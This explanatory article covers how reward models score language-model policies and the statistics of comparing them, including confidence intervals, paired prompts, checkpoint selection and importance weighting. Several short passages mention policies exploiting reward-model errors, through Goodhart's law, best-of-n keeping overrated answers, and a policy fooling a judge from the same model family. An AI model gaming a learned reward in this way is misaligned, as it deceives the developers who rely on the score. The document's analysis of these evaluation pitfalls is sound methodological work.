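# Using a reward model to compare aligned language models: how the score is computed and how far it can be trusted

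## Policies, reward models and the score used to compare them

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would like that response. Developers build reward models mainly to train language models, but they also use them to compare language models. Two models answer the same fixed list of prompts (the evaluation prompt set), the reward model scores every answer, and the researcher judges the model with the higher average score to be better. No human has to read the answers, but whether this method picks the right model depends on how the scores are produced.

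### Policies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the software draws one at random from that distribution, so the same question asked twice usually gets two different answers. Researchers borrow the term *policy* from reinforcement learning to describe such a model as a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses "language model" and "policy" interchangeably. Strictly, the policy also includes the sampling settings. The same network at a higher temperature (a setting that flattens the distribution and makes unlikely words more common) is a different policy and can be much worse.

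An aligned policy starts from a network trained to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains that network to imitate good responses written by people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human choices between responses, then adjusts the policy, usually with the PPO algorithm, so that its responses score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses the human choices directly, without a separate reward model, to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the same kind of data but aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. This keeps the policy from changing without limit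 when everyone agrees on a pair.

RLHF, DPO and IPO all hold the new policy near a reference policy, usually the SFT model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the new policy gives a response a probability of 0.08 and the reference gave it 0.02, the log ratio is log 4, about 1.39. The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios over the responses the new policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. RLHF maximizes the reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence. One reason for this penalty, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, is to stop the policy from drifting away from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar text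 will also misjudge it when used to compare models.

### Training a reward model from pairs

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A policy produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

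$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training then looks for the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

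*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the reward model used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The developers took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In a test with the labelers split into groups, the reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a group they had never seen 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, so on single pairs the reward models agreed with labelers nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other.

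The Bradley–Terry formula rests on several assumptions about annotators, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. Each response has a definite underlying value. An annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Assuming a Gaussian distribution instead would give a different formula for the same choices.

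The formula comes from ranking competitors who each play many matches. Public chatbot arenas still fit that description, and Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score directly. The reward model therefore has to learn a general mapping from text to score and extrapolate. When it later evaluates a policy, annotators have compared almost none of the responses it scores.

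Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the formula can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite gap between the two responses' scores. In practice, regularization keeps the gap finite, and the reward model underfits. The size of a large gap therefore reflects the training settings as well as human opinion, which matters when averaging such gaps. The zero point is a convention, because the loss uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. The InstructGPT developers shifted the scale so that their labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

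### Expected reward

The quantity that the comparison is after is the expected reward of a policy, which some authors call its utility:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The inner average is over the responses the policy might generate for one prompt, and the outer average is over the prompts $D$. There are too many possible responses to list, so researchers sample a few per prompt, often just one, which introduces some sampling error.

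$J$ has two versions, which average different rewards. The proxy reward $\hat r(x,y)$ is the trained reward model's output, and the true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is the quality that output is meant to measure. Researchers compute the average of $\hat r$ but want to know the average of $r^*$.

Sriraman and Block doubt that the average true reward is always meaningful. They argue that if people only supply comparisons, it is unclear whether any numerical true reward exists beyond the ordering those comparisons imply. They prefer the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one policy's response beats another's, with ties counted as half. Their objection is fair for open-ended writing but has less force where a response is simply right or wrong, because the average true reward and the win rate then coincide up to a constant factor, as they note.

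### One prompt, two policies

Suppose a developer has two candidate policies, A and B, and the evaluation prompt set contains the question "The leaves of my houseplant are turning yellow. What should I check first?" Each policy answers four times, and the reward model scores the answers. The scores here are invented.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
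| Policy A | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Policy B | 2.3 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

On this prompt, A leads by 0.4. The developer repeats this for the other 499 prompts, then averages each policy's per-prompt averages. If the results are, say, 0.74 for A and 0.61 for B, the developer ships A.

B did produce the highest-scoring answer, though. It scored 2.3 and A's best scored 1.9, so under the Bradley–Terry formula people would prefer B's answer about 60% of the time. If the product sampled four answers each time and showed the user only the one with the highest score, B would score higher than A on this prompt. Sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest is called *best-of-n*. It effectively turns the old policy into a new one without further training. However, it takes $n$ times as much compute to run, and it also selects for the reward model's mistakes,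 since an overrated answer is more likely to be kept.

Suppose an experienced gardener grades the same eight answers on the same scale, and the averages are 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B. Perhaps A's answers were fluent and reassuring but didn't mention overwatering. The reward model overrated A by 0.5 and underrated B by 0.1, which was enough to reverse their order. The developer could not have detected these errors from the original calculation.

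### What people decide with the number

The InstructGPT developers selected their final supervised model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. The more conventional criterion, the model's error in predicting held-out demonstrations, began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both the reward score and human ratings, so the score was the better guide. The developers also used it to pick checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) for two rival models fine-tuned on public datasets, and to choose the text placed before GPT-3's prompts, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best wording. For the main comparison between models, however, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* relies on the preferences of human labelers.

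A more ambitious use of the score is to rank alignment methods. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and other methods on a task where the policy continues film reviews in a positive tone. Every 100 steps in each of 22 training runs, they measured the average reward on test prompts and the KL divergence from the reference policy, because a slightly higher reward with a much larger divergence is not necessarily an improvement. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Unusually, the comparison did not rely on a proxy, because a sentiment classifier defined the true reward.

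For summaries and dialogue, where no true reward function was available, *Direct Preference Optimization* used an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. GPT-4 chose between each method's output and a reference text. To check the judge, the paper also compared summaries from DPO directly with those from PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked about conciseness, so the wording of the prompt changed which method won. The first prompt agreed with human raters slightly more often on individual pairs, 70% against 67%, but it ranked the two methods in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with people more often on single pairs can still be worse at ranking policies.

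The score can also be used to price training data. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, ask what a fair price for a preference dataset would be. One measure of worth they allow is the average reward-model score, on fixed prompts, of the policy trained on the dataset. They point out that any such value depends on the measure chosen. When they scored the same datasets with several reward models, the estimated contributions changed.

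### Reward models as evaluation metrics

Researchers were scoring machine-written text automatically long before reward models existed. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a generated text shares with a human reference, and some later metrics are trained networks. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that these metrics and reward models do the same job, since both take generated content and return a quality score that should match human judgment. They differ mainly in breadth. A metric tends to cover one aspect of quality, while a reward model has to cover nearly everything a user might ask for. In the 2010s, researchers also used word-overlap metrics as training rewards, and their systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored well.

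If reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object, researchers in each field should be citing the other. Gehrmann checked this by collecting up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searching the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for keywords. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to their own field, compared with 15–20% for metrics papers. Gehrmann warns that the exact figures depend on the keywords. The gap between 40% and 15–20% is especially uncertain, because the reward-model list included broad words like "policy" while the metrics list had only "metric" and its plural. The low rate of citation between the fields is a more reliable finding, since it held up in smaller samples and the venues that the papers cite show a similar divide.

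Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a reward-model benchmark that tests whether a model can pick which of two hard-to-separate translations human raters scored higher. On translations from English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, and into German it came within a point of the best large model. On translations into English, it trailed by 12 points from German and 18 from Chinese. These results show that reward-model researchers left a useful baseline untested, but not that metrics are better in general. The metrics literature also has terms for the puzzle in the GPT-4 results above. *Segment-level* performance is whether a metric orders individual pairs of outputs correctly, and *system-level* performance is whether it ranks whole systems correctly. A metric that does well at one does not always do well at the other.

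Gehrmann still opposes merging the fields or using one tool for both jobs, mainly because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A learned score can follow human preferences well on typical text but diverge from them on rare inputs, and training against the score can steer a policy towards exactly those inputs. Gehrmann also worries about monoculture. If everyone optimizes for the same few benchmarks, models will overfit to them together.

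Some researchers already avoid scoring a policy with the same model that rewarded it during training. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B supplied the rewards during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B, which had no part in training or in selecting responses, scored the finished policies on held-out examples. Both judges come from the same model family, however, so a policy that learned to exploit an error in the first could still score well with the second if they share that error.

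## Estimating expected reward from sampled responses

In the houseplant example, the developer averaged four scores per policy on one prompt, then did the same for 499 others. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a list of $n$ prompts before seeing any scores.
2. Draw $K$ independent responses to each prompt from policy A, and $K$ from policy B.
3. Score all of them with the same reward model.
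4. For each prompt $i$, average A's scores, average B's scores and subtract, which gives a difference $d_i$.
5. Average the $n$ differences. The result, $\hat\Delta$, estimates $J(\pi_A) - J(\pi_B)$.

The differences for individual prompts in step 4 are usually very noisy. On the houseplant question, A led by 0.4, but based on the spread of the eight scores, that lead has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.61, so it is almost no evidence of which policy is better on that question. Averaging over 500 prompts helps because independent errors mostly cancel. Identifying the better policy for each prompt requires many more responses per prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, drew 32 responses per prompt from every model because they wanted to send each question to the model most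 likely to answer it well.

### Settings to hold equal

The difference between two policies' average rewards reflects the policies themselves only if everything else was the same, most obviously the sampling temperature. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter writing model scored higher on a writing benchmark at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 than at lower ones. If a developer samples policy A at 0.7 and policy B at 0.2, the difference in their scores may therefore be mostly due to temperature.

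Setting both temperatures to zero removes the sampling noise, because each model then always picks the most probable next word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the point is to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, for an average score of 2/3. At temperature zero, its average score rises to 3/4 and the variance between questions rises about fivefold. Repeated sampling cannot reduce the variance between questions.

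Length limits can favor one policy without anyone noticing. In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), two small models generated 3,246 responses, of which 172 hit the length cap, 142 from one model and 30 from the other. A cut-off response will probably score worse than the finished version would have. Unless the product has the same cap, that penalty doesn't reflect how the policy would perform in use.

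Both policies need the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's question), but this doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the wording may suit one policy better. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the system prompt, the tools and the control loop around a model as one "harness". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the effect of harnesses favoring particular models had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 once Messing accounted for the choice of harness. A developer comparing two policies could repeat the evaluation with two or three system prompts and check whether the same policy scores higher each time.

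A chat template is the set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the response begins. Each policy needs its own template to generate text, but the reward model should receive both policies' responses in the format it was trained on. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much higher reward models score a response under its own prompt than under an unrelated one. Removing the marker that ends the text cut this margin by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of five reward models. A script that strips the end marker from B's responses but leaves it on A's could create a score gap between two identical policies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that removing the earlier turns of a conversation moved the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models they scored. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward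 models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on one test under one template, and between 0.693 and 0.787 under another.

Numerical precision matters less, provided it is the same for both. Reward models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2 but 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, so scores near 20 are coarse. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports steps of 0.125 in a language model's scores for multiple-choice answers. Processing eight texts at a time instead of one changed those scores by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. These errors go in both directions and should largely average out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models in 32-bit precision on different hardware, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher.

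However, a correlation cannot reveal a constant shift in scores. If a developer scores A's responses in one format and B's in another, any such shift between the formats becomes part of the measured difference between A and B. The developer can avoid this by scoring both sets in one job, in mixed order.

The numerical precision of the policies can matter more. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared models in bfloat16 with the same models compressed to 4 bits. Benchmark scores changed by an average of about 2 percentage points for two models and 3.8 for a third, and the largest change was 20.7 points. Hardware settings can also change the responses, even at a fixed precision. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16 scored from 37% to 53% on one benchmark as the batch size and number of processors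 changed. In 32-bit precision, it scored 43% every time.

### The variance of the difference

Suppose both policies have answered under the same conditions. Write $\mu_{A,i}$ for A's expected reward on prompt $i$, the average it would reach with unlimited sampling, and $\mu_{B,i}$ for B's. The true gap on that prompt is $g_i = \mu_{A,i} - \mu_{B,i}$. The measured difference is the true gap plus the sampling errors of the two averages:

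$$d_i = g_i + \bar\varepsilon_{A,i} - \bar\varepsilon_{B,i}$$

Let $t^2$ be the variance of the true gap across prompts. It is large when A is much better on some prompts and much worse on others. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the scores a single policy gets when it answers the same prompt repeatedly, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both policies. An average of $K$ independent scores has variance $s^2/K$. The two policies' sampling errors are independent of each other, so their variances add, and they average zero on every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the true gap. Each $d_i$ therefore has variance $t^2 + 2s^2/K$, and the average over $n$ independently chosen prompts has variance

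$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{t^2 + 2s^2/K}{n}$$

Miller derives the same expression, with a separate sampling variance and number of responses for each policy.

If $n = 500$, $t^2 = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 1$, then with one response per prompt the variance is $2.5/500 = 0.005$ and the standard error is 0.071. With four responses per prompt, the variance is $1/500 = 0.002$ and the standard error is 0.045. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the earlier example, A averaged 0.74 and B 0.61, a lead of 0.13. With four responses per prompt, the interval for this lead runs from 0.04 to 0.22, which is good evidence that A has the higher expected reward. With one response per prompt, it runs from −0.01 to 0.27, so the developer can't rule out a tie.

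Nobody has to know $t^2$ or $s^2$ to compute the interval, because the spread of the measured differences already includes both:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_i - \hat\Delta\big)^2}$$

A common mistake is to treat the four responses to each prompt as independent observations. In the example, that would mean 2,000 differences with a variance of 2.5 each, giving a standard error of 0.035 instead of the correct 0.045. Miller warns against this kind of pooling because four responses to the same prompt provide information about only one prompt.

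Related prompts cause a similar problem. If the list contains several questions about one document, or one question in ten languages, the differences within each group tend to be correlated. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up the products of deviations within each group, which treats the group as the unit. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error for one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. The formulas also assume a reasonably large $n$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that intervals of this kind are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but should not be used below a few hundred.

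### Why both policies should answer the same prompts

Some prompts get high scores whichever policy answers them. A reward model may give almost any competent reply to a simple factual question 3 points and almost any reply to a vague request −1. These differences, along with any prompt offset, cancel when one policy's scores are subtracted from the other's, as long as both policies answer the same prompts. Otherwise, the differences add noise to the comparison.

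Suppose the prompt means $\mu_{A,i}$ and $\mu_{B,i}$ each have variance 4 across prompts. If the two policies answer separate sets of 500 prompts, with one response per prompt, each average has variance $(4 + 1)/500 = 0.01$. The difference between the averages then has variance 0.02 and standard error 0.141, which is twice the standard error with shared prompts.

| Design, 500 prompts per policy | Standard error | 95% interval for a lead of 0.13 |
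|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, 1 response each | 0.071 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Same prompts, 4 responses each | 0.045 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Different prompts, 1 response each | 0.141 | −0.15 to 0.41 |
| Different prompts, 4 responses each | 0.130 | −0.13 to 0.39 |

Extra responses barely help in the unpaired design, because most of the noise comes from which prompts each policy happened to get.

The variance of 4 somewhat overstates the benefit of pairing. It means that 80% of the score variance is between prompts, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated between 45% and 65% for eighteen reward models and judges on HelpSteer, a set of human-rated responses. If half the variance were between prompts, the unpaired standard error with one response per prompt would be 0.089, still larger than 0.071.

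The researchers also tested an unpaired ranking. They assigned each of five small policies one of four overlapping subsets of prompts, such as the longer half or the half on certain topics, and ranked the policies by average score. Over twenty random assignments, the ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model.

Paired comparisons also require a score for every model on each question. The evaluator in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sometimes failed to return a result, so the paper compared models only on questions where all of them had valid scores. For one set of comparisons, this left 3,140 of 3,671 questions. This is better than averaging each model over whichever questions it has scores for, although the excluded questions may not be typical.

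### More responses or more prompts

If prompts are unlimited and the total number of responses is fixed, it is always better to sample one response to each of many prompts than several responses to each of fewer prompts. The sampling part of the variance, $2s^2/(nK)$, depends only on the total number of responses, while the prompt part, $t^2/n$, shrinks only when $n$ grows. With the same values, 2,000 prompts answered once give a standard error of 0.035, compared with 0.045 for 500 prompts answered four times.

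Good prompts do cost something, however. If obtaining a prompt costs $c$ times as much as generating and scoring one response from each policy, minimizing the variance for a given budget gives

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{t^2}\,c}$$

which comes to four responses per prompt when $c = 4$ in the example. With an existing prompt set, $n$ is fixed and $K$ is the only thing left to change.

Whether a larger $K$ is worthwhile depends on how $2s^2$ compares with $t^2$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated both for many pairs of language models and found that sampling noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. Between two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and worked on software tasks, it was about a sixth. Averaging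 over several responses therefore helps most when the two policies are closely related, as candidates from one developer often are. All of Wang's data come from tests where an answer is right or wrong, so the ratio could be quite different for reward-model scores on open-ended prompts. A pilot with a few responses per prompt would measure the ratio for a particular pair of policies.

The same variances tell a developer how many prompts to plan for. Miller's formula for detecting a true gap of $\delta$ with 80% probability, using a 5% significance test, is

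$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{t^2 + 2s^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

By this formula, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,960 prompts with one response each, or 785 with four. If the two policies were given different prompts, it would take about 7,850 per policy. 500 prompts with four responses each are enough to reliably detect gaps down to 0.125, so the lead of 0.13 was barely large enough to detect reliably.

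### Claims about one fixed prompt set

The term $t^2/n$ accounts for how much the average gap would vary across different sets of 500 prompts. The error bar should include it when the claim is about prompts like these in general, which is nearly always what a developer wants to know. The term should be omitted if the claim is only about these particular prompts. For example, a company might have 500 approved support questions that make up the whole job, or might want to check that an update hasn't lowered the score on a fixed regression suite.

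NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, calls the two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the running example with one response per prompt, dropping $t^2$ lowers the standard error from 0.071 to 0.063, and the interval for A's lead of 0.13 becomes 0.01 to 0.25. The developer could say that A beats B on these 500 prompts but not that it would beat B on another 500.

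Computing this narrower interval requires at least two responses per prompt, because a single response gives no information about $s^2$. The variance of the $d_i$ is an estimate of $t^2 + 2s^2/K$, so the developer has to subtract the sampling part, $2s^2/K$, to get $t^2$. In the example with $K = 4$, the variance is 1.0 and the sampling part is 0.5, so skipping the subtraction would double the estimate of $t^2$. When Wang skipped it on MATH500 with five responses per question, the relative error was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

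Some published error bars leave out $t^2$ even though they accompany general claims. Messing lists several benchmarks whose intervals come only from rerunning the same tasks, and suggests treating these intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Variation between training runs

All of these intervals show whether one particular network, A, has a higher expected reward than another, B. They aren't enough to tell whether A's training method is better than B's, because repeating the same training with a different random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices) gives a different network with a different expected reward.

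Differences between training runs can be large. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are good. When the training inputs were formatted like the test, 16 of 32 OLMo-2 runs changed the model's score by more than ten points, some up and some down. With another kind of input, none of the 32 did. Someone who had done only one of those 16 runs could have measured the resulting model's score very precisely and still drawn a badly wrong conclusion about the training method. Random rewards are an extreme case, though, and ordinary training is probably more repeatable.

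If a method's expected reward varies between training runs with variance $u^2$, and the developer trains $R$ policies per method, the variance of the comparison increases by $2u^2/R$. Using more prompts or responses does not reduce this term. With $u = 0.1$ and one run per method, the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.148, and the lead of 0.13 is no longer evidence for the method. With three runs per method, evaluated on the same prompts, this term alone still contributes a standard error of 0.082.

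Evaluating one checkpoint three times reduces only the sampling noise, so it can't replace three training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* states which results average three evaluations of the same checkpoint and which come from separately trained seeds. A developer who only has to choose which of two finished policies to ship can ignore $u^2$.

### The best of many checkpoints

Developers often score many candidate models and keep the highest-scoring one, as OpenAI did when choosing checkpoints for InstructGPT. The chosen model's score is then too high on average, even if each candidate's score is unbiased, because a candidate is more likely to be chosen if random error raised its score.

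Messing gives the expected inflation for $m$ equally good candidates as $\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)]\cdot\sigma$, where the $Z$s are independent standard normal draws and $\sigma$ is the noise in each candidate's score. For 20 candidates, the expected maximum is 1.87. In the running example with one response per prompt, the standard error of a difference is 0.071, so the noise in each policy's score is about 0.05. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would look about 0.09 better than it is, which is most of the 0.13 lead that seemed worth acting on. Checkpoints from one run tend to do well on the same prompts, but this lowers the figure only to about 0.08, because most of the noise comes from sampling responses. If some checkpoints really are better than others, the inflation is smaller.

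Choosing the winner on one set of prompts and measuring it on another corrects the inflation. Sampling new responses to the old prompts removes only part of it, since the winner may also have scored highest because those prompts happened to suit it. Averaging over neighboring checkpoints also helps when comparing two training runs. Wang compared two runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

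When a comparison relies on one reward model, that model's systematic errors do not shrink as the number of prompts $n$ grows, and the confidence interval leaves them out. A single LLM judge has the same weakness. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers, by submitting 27 variants and publishing only the best. At a typical number of votes per model, the gain would be about 10 points on the site's rating scale. It would be 41 points if one LLM judge with one prompt replaced the voters, and 7 points if an average over three judges and five prompts replaced them. Voting noise shrinks as votes accumulate, but a single judge's preferences stay the same however many answers it scores.

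### Reweighting logged responses

Sampling from every new policy costs compute, and a developer may already have thousands of scored responses from policy A. In principle these can be used to estimate B's expected reward without generating anything. If B is twice as likely as A to give a certain response, that response should count twice. In general, each response gets a weight equal to the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, a technique known as importance weighting:

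$$J(\pi_B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid x)}\big[w(x,y)\,r(x,y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_B(y \mid x)}{\pi_A(y \mid x)}$$

The identity is exact as long as A can produce every response that B can, but the weights can be very large. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weight is a product of per-token ratios. Suppose that on B's own responses the log of this ratio averages 0.02 per token, about what you get when A gives a token a probability of 0.50 and B gives it 0.51. Over 500 tokens the logs add up to 10, so the weight is $e^{10}$, and A would produce a typical response of B's about 22,000 times less often than B does.

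The weights average exactly 1 over A's responses, so if a few are enormous, nearly all the others must be close to zero. The average log ratio over B's responses is the KL divergence of B from A, which gives a lower bound on how widely the weights vary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[w] \;\ge\; e^{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[\log w]} = e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B \| \pi_A)} = e^{10}$$

The variance of a single weight is therefore at least 22,000. Reducing the standard error of the average weight to 0.1 would take at least 2.2 million logged responses. A log of a few thousand will usually contain none of the responses with large weights, so the estimate will be close to zero however well B performs. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the scale, but the result then depends on a handful of responses. Capping the weights as well makes the estimate more stable but pulls it towards A's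 own average, which obscures the difference the developer is trying to measure.

Sriraman and Block think probability ratios between policies are unlikely to stay below a fixed bound for responses as long as those current models write, although some earlier analyses of best-of-n assume they do. Reweighting also failed when tested in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a study of cheap judges corrected with human labels.

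Rounding adds a smaller error. On a 4-billion-parameter model, *Relax* (2026) found that the log probabilities computed by the training and text-generation software in bfloat16 differed by an average of 0.0122 per token. If these differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would typically change the weight of a 500-token response by a factor of about 1.4. In fp16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits than bfloat16, the average difference was only 0.0016.

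Reweighting can still work when responses are only a few tokens long, such as a label or a yes-or-no answer, or when the two models are checkpoints only a few training steps apart. With an average log ratio of 0.02 per token, a ten-token answer has a typical weight of 1.2.

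## What an average reward means, and when it disagrees with win rate

A developer can measure a policy's average score as precisely as they like by sampling enough prompts and responses. But an average of 0.74 has no meaning by itself, because preference data don't determine the zero point of the scale, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Prompt offsets

Take any reward $r$, choose any function $c$ that depends only on the prompt, and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

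$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ assign the same probability to every recorded choice and have the same training loss. In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) concludes that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

Conversely, if two rewards $r$ and $r'$ give the same probability for every pair of responses, their score differences must match, because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference. So if $c(x) = r'(x,y_0) - r(x,y_0)$ for one response $y_0$ to a prompt $x$, the two rewards differ by $c(x)$ on every other response to that prompt. Even with unlimited data, this *prompt offset* $c(x)$ stays undetermined, but everything else about the reward is determined. That includes the unit, because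 doubling every score would raise the probability that goes with a one-point lead from 73% to 88%, which would change the fit to the data.

A reward model could therefore add 5 points to every answer about yellowing houseplants and predict people's choices as well as before. When policies A and B answer the same prompts equally often, an offset raises both averages by $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[c(x)]$ and the difference stays the same. If A's prompts come from a distribution $D_A$ and B's from $D_B$, the difference changes by

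$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_B}[c(x)]$$

which could be any number. With the earlier reward model that gave factual answers 3 points and answers to vague requests −1, A gains 0.4 from the mix alone if factual questions make up 60% of A's prompts and 50% of B's. That is about three times the 0.13 lead in the running example. The same thing can happen on a shared prompt list if some of B's responses failed to generate and the developer pools whatever scores exist.

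The absolute level of an average is equally uninformative. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) judged summaries with a gold reward model, which stands in for the true reward in a simulated experiment. A policy trained with PPO averaged −8.62 but still beat the dataset's reference summaries 59.6% of the time, according to the same reward model. The best policy in that comparison averaged −7.28 and won 71.7% of the time.

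Fixed score thresholds have the same problem. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind, five of the six kept 46% to 60%. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, since the two datasets drew theirs from different sources, but the scores alone don't show how much.

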